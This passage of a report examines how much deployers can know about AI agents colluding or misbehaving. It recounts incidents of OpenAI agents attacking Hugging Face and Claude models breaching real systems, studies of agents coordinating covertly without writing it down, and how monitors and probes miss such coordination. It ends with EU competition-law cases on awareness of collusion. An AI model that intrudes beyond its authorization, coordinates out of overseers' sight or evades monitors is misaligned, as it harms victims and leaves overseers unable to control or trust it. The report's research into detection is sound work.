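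OpenAI now expects staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 responders might have had to stop the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

### Anthropic searches its old records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 past test runs. By the next day, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside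 company that built the tests, had noticed.

In the two cases where Anthropic had managed to reach the victims, they hadn't noticed the breaches either. Without the review, the breaches might have gone undetected.

Each run in these incidents involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to work with other agents, so the incidents are not examples of coordination. But they show that a deployer can hold evidence without knowing what it contains. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the breach and responded inadequately. Anthropic reports no comparable warning, but it held transcripts of the breaches for up to three months before anyone searched them.

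The speed of the search weakens any argument that checking would have been impractical. If a company can find three intrusions within about a day of starting to look, a court may ask why it didn't look earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A quick search can also miss incidents. In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that its first scan had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity. After the July review, Anthropic's managers could have honestly but wrongly believed that they knew of every serious breach.

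Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and wrote that Claude had believed its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote. OpenAI's early account of its agents' motives needed correcting too, so a company's reports in the first weeks after an incident may not reliably show even what it knows by then.

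### The official inquiries

By early November 2026, three American states had subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal demand for information, not a finding that the company broke the law.

| Authority | Latest reported step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Subpoena announced August 24 | Possible breach of state consumer-protection law over the Hugging Face attack |
| California | Investigation opened in September, subpoena announced October 1 | Cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, including the attack |
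| Delaware | Subpoena reported November 2 | OpenAI, following the attack |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigation reported at the end of September | OpenAI and other AI developers |

Alabama had already joined other states in a letter demanding that OpenAI stop such tests until it showed that it could run them safely. In announcing the subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI's own timeline suggests a different problem. Its tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them, but the response failed to prevent the attack.

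California's inquiry is wider and includes the Hugging Face attack as one part, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The Delaware Department of Justice approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year before serving its subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The federal inquiry is the least certain of the four. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions only reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of several developers.

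Alabama's demands bear most directly on what OpenAI knew. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) asks for all material on OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion. It also asks OpenAI to identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety of its model testing. OpenAI must also hand over any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and records of what the company did about them. Those documents could show whether the internal team's observation in May reached the responders who let the run continue on June 27, and whether anyone warned the leaders before the restart on July 7.

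## How much of its agents' coordination can a deployer see?

OpenAI could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because it had kept its agents' messages, actions and reasoning. A shop that rents a pricing agent may have only part of such a record for its own agent, and it has almost nothing on its rival's. The records a company can see limit both what it actually knows and what a court could fairly say it should have known.

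A deployer can collect four main kinds of evidence: logs of what its agents write and do, the reasoning behind those actions, records that link several agents, and outcomes such as prices. A developer can also examine the model's internals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

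### Messages and actions

Logs are usually the easiest evidence to collect, because the software that runs an agent already handles its messages and tool calls. Reading them takes much more work. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 190 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents posted in six days. Companies therefore typically have one AI model review another's work, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

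A deployer can learn from a log that its agents communicate and, if they write plainly, what they communicate about. The log is less useful for finding out why an agent acted. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that a monitor may see an action but not the stored memories that prompted it. The shop's log might show that its agent raised the price to 12 on a Tuesday, but not that the agent had just looked up an offer its rival made the week before.

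A log also covers only the channels somebody thought to record. OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, in a test at AISI, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. A deployer that logged only its official messaging tool would have missed both.

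Even a complete log may contain no evidence of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, the researchers secretly told one or more members to push for the worse option. In 57% of these collusion attempts, no colluding member argued for that option in public before the vote. A monitor given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when set to raise false alarms in at most 1% of innocent discussions.

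*Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that agents could also identify willing partners from clues in ordinary discussion, and that monitors with access to the whole conversation missed many of these approaches. A clue could be clear enough for another agent to act on but too vague for a monitor to justify stepping in. The shop's engineer has an easier job because "We both hold at 12" states the agreement explicitly.

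### The agent's reasoning

Monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). For example, when Fable 5 sent an email turning down a cartel, only its reasoning revealed what it planned to do. Reasoning takes more work to review than messages, because a model may write several pages of it before sending one line.

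A model's written reasoning can also be useless. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the main danger as a model reasoning illegibly or without writing its reasoning down. A separate problem is that the written reasoning may not match what drove the decision.

Agents that nobody has told to collude can do so and almost never mention it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes an experiment in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check, but they sometimes accepted it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. An agent's written justification or later reflection mentioned the coordination in only 2 of those 229. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the agents were just judging badly, and a deployer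 reading the same records would have the same difficulty.

Published detection rates for monitors vary widely, even for single agents. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that three rounds of improvement cut the share of sabotage attempts that one AISI monitor missed from 67% to 6%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that another monitor, which read both actions and reasoning, missed under 1% of sabotage in one test and 23% in a harder one. A vendor's advertised 99% detection rate may be accurate, but for a test that has little in common with the customer's business.

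These rates can also become outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A deployer that tested its monitor in the spring and has since upgraded its agents can't assume the monitor still works as well.

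### What separate reviews miss

Suppose a retailer runs one agent per region, and each agent stops selling a product that a competitor also stocks there. Anyone who reads only one agent's log will see an ordinary stocking decision. Someone who reads all the logs together may notice that, in each region, the competitor has stopped selling the other products both companies stocked, and that the two companies have divided up the market.

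Anderson concludes that being able to monitor each agent doesn't guarantee being able to monitor the group. Monitoring only the group isn't enough either. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* warns that an average across a team can hide one agent that is behaving strangely. A deployer therefore needs to be able to switch between viewing the group and viewing individual agents.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much linking records helps. They simulated hacking campaigns in which each agent's part looked harmless, and mixed them into ordinary traffic. One monitor judged each conversation separately. The other also grouped similar conversations from different accounts and had a language model examine the suspicious groups.

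With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and both monitors wrongly blocking about 1.5% of the harmless ones, the linked monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the separate monitor caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one and a similar false-alarm rate, the linked monitor caught between 81% and 87%, and the separate monitor caught 75%. Linking added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

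Linking helped, but the linked monitor still missed about a third of campaigns in the more realistic mix. An attacker directed these campaigns, and agents that drift into coordination on their own may leave different traces. The monitor in this study also had to work out which accounts belonged together, whereas a deployer like the retailer already knows which agents are its own. But the retailer has to keep their records in one place long enough to compare them, which raises storage costs and lets more staff see sensitive material.

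### Signals inside the model

Researchers have tried to detect collusion without relying on what agents write. They train a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally and estimates whether the model is colluding. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes a system that runs a probe on every agent and combines the results across the group.

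The system did extremely well on committees like those it was trained on. In a card game where two agents secretly signaled each other, one method caught every case at a 1% false-alarm rate. On other unfamiliar tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught 38% of cases. For the two agents that approved each other's work without being told to collude, three of the five methods did no better than guessing. Given a random collusive round and a random non-collusive one, the best method picked out the collusive round about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

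Mohsin and Rahman offer an explanation for the gap. In earlier tests, all of the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had been told to collude, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that were told to collude but refused. A probe built using the published method couldn't distinguish the refusers from the colluders, and a rival detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders. A probe trained instead on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

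A probe that mainly detects instructions would be of little use to the shop, which never gave one. But Mohsin and Rahman's probes did detect agents whose collusive goal came from training and appeared nowhere in their instructions. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, though, which a company renting an agent normally lacks.

### Prices and complaints

Prices can reveal harm that doesn't appear in the agents' messages. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed a statistical audit that a regulator could run on the data a seller's algorithm collects. The audit is based on regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging a different price if everything else, including its competitors' prices, had stayed the same.

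In Lee's simulated market, a seller charging the monopoly price had a regret of 0.14, meaning it could have earned 0.14 more in that round by undercutting the others. Regret doesn't include the retaliation that would have followed, so it stays high for a colluding seller. A seller that is competing well has low regret because its price is already close to the most profitable one.

The audit uses a strict version called calibrated regret, which checks each price separately. For the shop, the auditor would take all the days it charged 12 and calculate whether another price would have earned more on them. A looser test would compare the shop's whole record with the best single price over the same period. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a competitor can manipulate an algorithm that passes only the looser test into charging more than the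 competitive price.

An auditor also has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller never charged. The 2024 version required the algorithm to try every available price occasionally, which costs the seller money. The 2025 version drops this requirement and has the auditor assume the highest regret consistent with the data. Both versions need enough data to be reliable, and if the shop sets one price a day, it will have only 60 observations by the time its managers learn of the arrangement.

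The shop could run such an audit on itself without reading any messages. If it failed, it would know that something was wrong with its prices, but not whether its agent had made an agreement or had experimented too little. The 2025 paper interprets the audit as suggesting a per se rule, under which failing would be enough to condemn the seller. A regulator applying that rule wouldn't need to establish what anyone at the shop knew.

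A deployer can also learn about outcomes from complaints, and outsiders sometimes have better evidence than the deployer, as Hugging Face did. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that independent researchers discovered another attack by OpenAI agents, which took place in May and targeted the software service RubyGems. Receiving complaints takes little effort, but somebody has to read them, and they normally arrive after the damage.

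### What one alert is worth

Suppose a deployer runs its agents 100,000 times, and 100 of those runs involve harmful coordination. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. That gives 90 true alerts and 999 false ones:

share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that most alerts are false, even though the monitor flags only 1% of harmless runs. An alert raises the chance that a run is harmful from 0.1% to about 8%, so a flagged run is still probably harmless.

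A company can be nearly certain that some alerts are real without knowing which ones. An engineer who closes one of the 1,089 alerts without reading it has about an eleven in twelve chance of being right. But closing all of them dismisses 90 real cases, and anyone who understands the monitor's error rates could have predicted roughly that number.

The absence of an alert doesn't prove much about the agents as a whole either, since the monitor has missed ten harmful runs. AISI adjusted a monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used it to count cheating attempts in its own tests and treated the count as a minimum.

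The table applies the same calculation to collusion monitors from the studies above, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. Researchers tested these monitors in simulations they had designed to give agents an opportunity to collude, so the last column is only a rough guide to real use.

| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | Share of alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every agent's public position (Mohsin and Rahman) | 5% | 0.5% |
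| Probes on unfamiliar tasks (*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*) | 38% | 3.7% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices (Mohsin and Rahman) | 45% | 4.3% |
| The monitor in the example | 90% | 8.3% |
| A monitor that misses nothing | 100% | 9.1% |

Catching more cases barely helps, as the last row shows, but reducing false alarms helps much more. If the example's monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs, almost half of its alerts would be real.

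The result also depends on how common harmful coordination is. Suppose a shop gives its agent the email addresses of its rivals, and one run in ten leads to price-fixing. The same monitor would then raise 9,000 true alerts and 900 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be true. A deployer can estimate its own rate by carefully reviewing a random sample of runs, including ones that the monitor didn't flag. The sample must be large when harm is rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain just one harmful run on average.

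A second monitor can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose the deployer passes all 1,089 alerts to another monitor that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real cases and about 10 of the 999 false alerts, so 89% of the confirmed alerts would be real. It would also miss nine more real cases, bringing the total missed to 19 out of 100.

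That calculation fails if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes. If the second one repeated half of the first one's false alarms, it would confirm 81 real cases and about 500 false ones, so only 14% of the confirmed cases would be real. Anderson recommends that a monitor be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may fail together. That is also a reason to use different models for the two monitors.

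The second check can also consist of asking the model follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring improved when researchers did this and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about the questions. A person can also do the second check. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,089 alerts would take about 180 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 hours for all 100,000 runs.

For the shop's engineer, the second check may take a few seconds. If the alert quotes "We both hold at 12", she can read the agreement herself and no longer has to rely on the 8%. If it shows only unusual traffic with an outside agent, she has a reason to open the log but doesn't yet know what is in it. OpenAI's responders got further on June 27, when they traced an alert to agents using a message board. After that, the monitor's false-alarm rate was no reason to doubt that the agents were communicating.

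### What a customer can see

The company that rents an agent usually sees less of what it does than the developer that built it, and the company sees much less of what a competitor's agent does. The table assumes that the agent runs on the developer's computers.

| Evidence | Developer | Company renting the agent | The same company, looking at a rival's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and actions | Whatever passes through its service | Its own agent's, if it keeps logs or the developer supplies them | Only messages exchanged with its own agent, and public actions |
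| Reasoning | Full text | Depends on the developer: full text, a summary or nothing | None |
| Model internals | Yes | No | No |
| Links between different companies' agents | Yes, among its own customers | No | No |
| Prices and sales | Only what customers put into the system | Its own, in full | Public prices, but not costs or sales |

A company can avoid some of these limits by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) used open models, which gave its researchers access to the models' complete reasoning and actions. The company could also run probes, though it would need staff to build and maintain them.

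Most customers would struggle to test for themselves whether an agent's reasoning is worth monitoring. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends that developers test this and publish the results in model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes disclosures on five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work. If developers adopted these proposals, a customer could learn before buying that its main safeguard was weak, and would find it harder to claim afterward that it hadn't known.

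The developer's wider view could matter most when competitors use the same service. If the shop and its rival both rent agents from one developer, that developer may hold the instructions, messages and reasoning of both, a combined record that neither shop could obtain. But it may not know that the two customers compete, and it may be monitoring for hackers rather than cartels.

The shop can't see the rival's instructions to its agent, or that agent's reasoning. If both prices had risen to 12 without any messages, the shop couldn't have told whether the rival's agent was responding to the shop's agent or had higher costs. But the two agents did exchange messages, and the shop's log contains both sides of the conversation, so reading that log would have been enough to discover the agreement.

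## When does EU competition law treat a firm as aware of collusion?

The shop's log contains an agreement that nobody has read. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar problem in 2016. The operator of a booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts, and some of the agencies said they had never read it. The Court had to explain when such an agency could count as part of a cartel.

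### Concerted practices

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from restricting competition, for example by fixing prices, through agreements or concerted practices that may affect trade between member states. A concerted practice falls short of an agreement. *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015* (Wathelet, 2015) describes it as coordination that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. Advocates General advise the Court of Justice, but their opinions don't bind it. On Wathelet's reading of earlier cases, a company doesn't have to realize that it is breaking Article 101, but it must have taken part deliberately, and the competition authority must show that it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct restricted competition.

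A concerted practice requires that companies concert with each other, that they then act on the market, and that the first causes the second. Causation would often be hard to prove, because a company can say it would have charged the same price anyway. Since *Anic*, a 1999 case about a plastics cartel, the Court has therefore presumed that companies which have concerted, and remain active on the market, take account of what they learned from their competitors.

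Suppose a rival tells the shop's sales manager on Monday that it will charge 12 from Friday, and she doesn't object. If the shop also charges 12 on Friday, the authority can presume that the price came from that conversation unless the shop shows otherwise. The presumption applies only once a company has concerted with a rival, and an authority can't use it to prove that the company received the rival's message.

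A concerted practice must also involve some contact. Article 101 requires companies to decide their policies independently and rules out direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals a company's own plans. Companies whose agents only watch each other's public prices, as in Lee's simulated market, can therefore argue that there is no concerted practice for them to be aware of.

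### The message in the booking system

Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran a booking system called E-TURAS that travel agencies used on their own websites. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the company's director emailed at least one agency on August 25, 2009, and asked it to vote on reducing the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator told at least two agencies through the internal mail system that discounts would be limited to 3% and that the system would cut larger ones automatically from 2 pm. Recipients had an hour and forty minutes to read the message before the limit took effect.

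Agencies could still give bigger discounts after that, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight of them advertised a 3% discount on their websites.

In 2012, Lithuania's Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. It gave immunity to the agency that reported the scheme and fined the others. The Council reasoned that agencies using the system could assume that the others would apply the same limit, and that those that didn't object had tacitly agreed. It also argued that agencies had to be careful and couldn't ignore messages about the tools they used in their business. This second argument relies on constructive knowledge, because it depends on what a careful agency would have read.

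Some agencies replied that they hadn't received or read the message, because the system brought in very little of their revenue. Others had made their first sale after the limit was in place, or had never sold anything through the system. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies were aware of the message, or ought to have been.

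The Court of Justice started from the rule that the authority has to prove the infringement. National law governs questions of evidence, including whether a sent message proves awareness, but national rules mustn't make it excessively difficult to enforce Article 101. Cartels rarely leave direct proof, so national courts have to accept circumstantial evidence if it is "objective and consistent".

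The presumption of innocence restricted this. The Court held that a national court could not conclude, merely because Eturas had sent the message, that the agencies even ought to have been aware of its content. If other evidence supported that conclusion, the court could presume that an agency had known from the day the message was sent. But the agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut this, for example by proving that it hadn't received the message, hadn't looked at that section of the system, or had looked only later. If an agency was unaware of the message, the automatic limit wasn't enough by itself to make it liable, and other evidence had to show that it had tacitly agreed.

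Lawrance and Linsner (2017) conclude that the Court required actual knowledge in *Eturas*, although an authority can prove it indirectly. This fits the judgment, because a travel agency that proves it didn't look at the message can rebut the presumption of awareness, even if a more careful business would have looked. K&L Gates, a law firm, thinks the ruling makes awareness harder to prove on online platforms. Someone who sits through a cartel meeting can hardly deny having heard the discussion, but someone who receives an email may not open it. Lawrance and Linsner nevertheless warn companies that deliberately avoiding knowledge might not protect them.

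### Objecting in time

In *Eturas*, the Court allowed national courts to presume that an agency had joined the concerted practice if it knew about the message and did nothing. The Court had already held that a company which sits silently through a cartel meeting encourages the cartel to continue and makes it harder to discover.

An agency could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself from the scheme or reporting it to the authorities. It didn't have to write to every competitor that had received the message, since it couldn't know which ones had. A clear objection to the system's administrator could be enough. The agency could also rebut the presumed link between the message and its own behavior by showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3%.

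The shop could use similar defenses if it acted promptly. It knows who its rival is, so it could object directly, or it could report the agreement and go back to charging 10. Quietly telling its own agent to stop would be riskier, because the rival wouldn't know about it and the shop would have to rely on its later prices to prove that it had withdrawn.

The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania applied the ruling in May 2016. It reviewed the evidence against each agency and sorted the agencies into three groups (see its *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case*, 2016).

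| What the evidence showed | Result |
|---|---|
| The agency knew about the limit and didn't oppose it | Liable |
| The agency knew about the limit and opposed it | Fine lifted |
| Not enough evidence that the agency knew | Fine lifted |

The court looked for admissions and other signs of knowledge, such as an agency reducing its discount after learning of the limit. It accepted systematic additional discounts as a sign of opposition. Eturas was also liable, because it had arranged the limit. The court didn't hold any agency liable merely because it should have known.

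Some agencies had admitted that they knew, which made the court's task easier. Lawrance and Linsner point out that it remains unclear how much evidence an authority would need if every agency denied knowing.

### The consultant who copied a tender

In the travel agencies' case, the factual question was whether employees had read the message. When a company delegates work to an outsider, that person may collude without anyone at the company knowing. The Court dealt with this problem six months later in a Latvian case, *VM Remonts*.

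The city of Jūrmala invited bids for a contract to supply food to schools and other educational establishments. Pārtikas kompānija set its own prices and hired a firm to help prepare its bid. That firm subcontracted the work to MMD lietas, which was also preparing bids for two competitors and didn't tell Pārtikas kompānija. An employee of MMD lietas apparently used Pārtikas kompānija's bid as a template, setting one competitor's bid about 5% below it and the other's 5% below that.

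Latvia's Competition Council fined all three bidders. A regional court annulled the decision against Pārtikas kompānija, because nothing showed that it had been involved, and the Council appealed. Latvia's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a company could be liable if none of its officers had known what its service provider was doing.

If an employee of Pārtikas kompānija had colluded with the competitors while doing their job, the managers' ignorance wouldn't have mattered. Wathelet cites settled case law that it is enough that a person authorized to act for the company took part, even if its principal managers neither acted nor knew. The Court reasoned that companies rarely give someone formal authority to break the law when sending them to a meeting, so requiring proof of such authority would let most cartels escape.

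Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, quotes the main passages of the judgment. The Court declined to apply the rule for employees to a provider that sells its services independently. Such a provider is a separate business, and its acts do not automatically count as its client's. The client can be liable if any one of these conditions holds:

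- The provider was in fact acting under the client's direction or control.
- The client was aware of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them by its own conduct.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive acts of its competitors and the provider, and was prepared to accept the risk.

The first condition can be met even if the client didn't know about the collusion. The second requires actual knowledge and intent. The Court specified that it isn't met when a provider, without telling the client, uses the client's sensitive information to complete competitors' bids.

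The third condition is harder to classify because its wording supports two readings. "Could reasonably have foreseen" suggests constructive knowledge, but a company that is "prepared to accept the risk" seems to have thought about it, as a reckless person does. A shop that never considered whether its agent might collude could argue that it never accepted the risk. An authority might answer that the shop accepted it by using the agent without checking.

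Sanchez-Graells thinks the third condition can never properly apply. The Court adapted it from *Anic*, where the company had attended meetings with other cartel members and could predict their behavior from what it saw there. A client that has attended no meetings and knows nothing about its provider's collusion has no comparable basis for prediction, so he regards any duty to foresee the collusion as "pure speculation".

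This objection is weaker for AI agents, because a shop can check published tests of the same model, such as Andon Labs' vending simulations, but usually has nothing equivalent for a firm of consultants. The objection still has some force when nobody has tested the model in a comparable market.

Wathelet had proposed a stricter rule, which the Court didn't adopt. He would have presumed the client liable unless it could show that the provider had exceeded its assigned tasks, that the client had chosen and supervised the provider carefully, and that the client had distanced itself from the collusion or reported it once it found out.

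### An employee, a contractor or a tool?

The Court's rule for independent providers covers businesses that offer services for payment. The developer of a rented pricing agent fits that description, but the agent itself does not because, unlike MMD lietas, it has no customers and earns no money of its own.

Even an outside agent can be so closely integrated into a company that the law treats the two as one business. According to Wathelet, EU courts have taken it as a sign of integration if the agent carries no economic risk or works only for that company, though he considers neither decisive. An AI pricing agent carries no risk, since the shop keeps the profit and bears the loss. The copy that prices the shop's product usually works only for the shop, even if the developer runs another copy for the rival. If one copy with a shared memory set prices for both shops, it would look more like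 MMD lietas.

A firm's liability also depends on the limits of its agent's job. The EU's General Court held the steel company voestalpine responsible for an outside agent's collusion without proof that the company knew about it. But the court excluded meetings about markets outside Italy, because the agent represented the company only in Italy, and it cut the fine from €22 million to €7.5 million. By analogy, a shop would struggle to disown a price agreement made by its AI pricing agent. It would have a better case if an agent it used only to arrange deliveries had started discussing prices.

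An AI agent also arguably resembles an outside contractor, because the developer shaped its behavior and the shop may be unable to read its reasoning. *VM Remonts*, however, focuses on direction and control. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* treats limited autonomy and legal or economic links to the client as signs that a provider isn't really independent. A shop that writes its agent's instructions and can switch it off at any time has considerable control, even if it can't predict each message.

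The European Commission takes a similar view in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Commission treats a pricing algorithm as under a company's control, much like an employee or a consultant working under its direction, so the company can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming the algorithm. The guidelines don't bind the Court. They also explain who is liable for an infringement but don't settle whether two programs can commit one if no person is aware of what they are doing.

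British guidance makes the same comparison in consumer law. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the guidance equates this with responsibility for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Bristows' *Pricing agents under enforcement spotlight* repeats the comparison when discussing price coordination. It is reasonable to predict that the comparison will apply there too, but the CMA's guidance covers the fair treatment of customers, where a business can often be liable without knowing about the violation.

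The comparison matters most for the first 20 days of the shop's agreement, before the alert.

| How a court treats the agent | Is the shop liable for the first 20 days? |
|---|---|
| Like an employee, or as part of the company | Probably yes, since pricing was the agent's job. The managers' ignorance is no defense |
| Like an independent service provider | Only if the shop directed or controlled it, knew and meant to contribute, or could have foreseen the agreement and accepted the risk |
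| As a tool | Probably not, unless somebody at the shop was aware of the agreement |

The tool comparison can help either side. If the agent is a tool, its price changes are the shop's own acts, so the shop can't blame a third party. But to be liable, the shop must still have cooperated knowingly. In *Eturas*, the automatic limit on discounts operated on the agencies' own websites, but that didn't make agencies liable if they were unaware of it.

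The differences are smaller after day 20. If the engineer read the alert and it quoted the agreement, the shop would struggle to argue that only its managers' knowledge counts. If she closed the alert without reading it, the dispute about the agent's status would continue.

### When only the agent reads the message

*Eturas* was about messages meant for people. Suppose instead that an AI agent reads the notice about the 3% limit in a travel agency's mailbox and lowers the agency's discounts, and no employee sees the notice. The agency could try to prove that nobody had looked at it, as in the Court's own example.

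There is a good argument against allowing that defense. If a clerk had opened the notice and changed the discounts, the managers' ignorance would have been irrelevant. The effect on competition is the same when software does the clerk's work, because outside information has still influenced the agency's prices. If the defense were allowed, a company could avoid becoming aware of collusion by leaving all contact with competitors to its AI agents.

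The agency can reply that the rule about employees only removes the need to prove what managers knew. A clerk still read the notice and could have objected. With an AI agent there may be no such person, and it is hard to say who tacitly approved. The Court also relied on the presumption of innocence, because Article 101 fines are penalties, and refused to infer awareness solely from the sending of the notice. Treating everything that reaches an agent as known to the company could come close to the inference the Court rejected.

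AI agents also make the circumstantial evidence harder to interpret. The Lithuanian court treated a reduced discount as a sign that an agency knew about the limit. If an AI agent reads a notice and changes the discount a second later, the change shows that the software processed the notice but is not evidence that anyone at the agency knew.

*Eturas* doesn't settle which side is right. The argument for treating the message as received is strongest when the company has authorized its agent both to correspond with competitors and to set prices, since the clerk would have done both. The shop's agent also did both, and it negotiated the price instead of just receiving a notice. The argument is weaker if an agent only sorts incoming mail and files the message without affecting prices.

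### Recent cases and guidance

European authorities have begun to act on AI pricing tools, but the cases so far resemble *Eturas* more than the shop. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero's AI assistant had potential to harm competition in multiple markets* (May 2026) criticized an assistant built into accounting software. The assistant compared a customer's figures with those of other businesses using the software, and could suggest that a company charging less than average consider raising its prices. Visma Dinero's chief executive had advertised the feature on LinkedIn with the example of a carpenter in Copenhagen charging 10% less than the local average. The authority learned about the feature from this kind of marketing, and Visma Dinero disabled it.

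The assistant only made suggestions, so a carpenter would have read each suggestion before changing a price and known that it drew on other carpenters' data. If an agent had made the change, the carpenter might have noticed only a higher price on the next invoice.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) sets out a stricter test than *Eturas* for businesses that share a pricing tool. They may be breaking the law if they can "reasonably expect" that its recommendations draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them so. This is close to constructive knowledge. In *Eturas*, the Court wouldn't presume even that the agencies ought to have known just because they had been sent a message. However, the CMA's test is advice to businesses, not a court ruling.

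The CMA also accepts that agents could in theory learn to coordinate without instructions. If they do so without anything amounting to an agreement or concerted practice, the UK's ban on collusion doesn't apply. The CMA may still be able to remedy the problem through a market investigation. It wouldn't have to show that the companies had reached any understanding, so what they knew would matter much less.

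The CMA suggests that companies test how a tool responds to different prompts and consider explicitly forbidding it to collude. These measures would help a company argue that it hadn't accepted the risk of collusion. But the pricing experiments suggest that an instruction alone may not prevent collusion.

An EU official named McCallum told a conference in Washington that the Commission has been reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale and has found what look like "some red flags", according to the regulatory news service MLex. McCallum noted that the Commission doesn't have to prove an agreement. It is less clear what it would do about agents that collude without their deployers' knowledge. In MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*, Emanuele Tarantino, the Commission's chief competition economist, calls for "serious reflections" on agents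 that collude on their own initiative.

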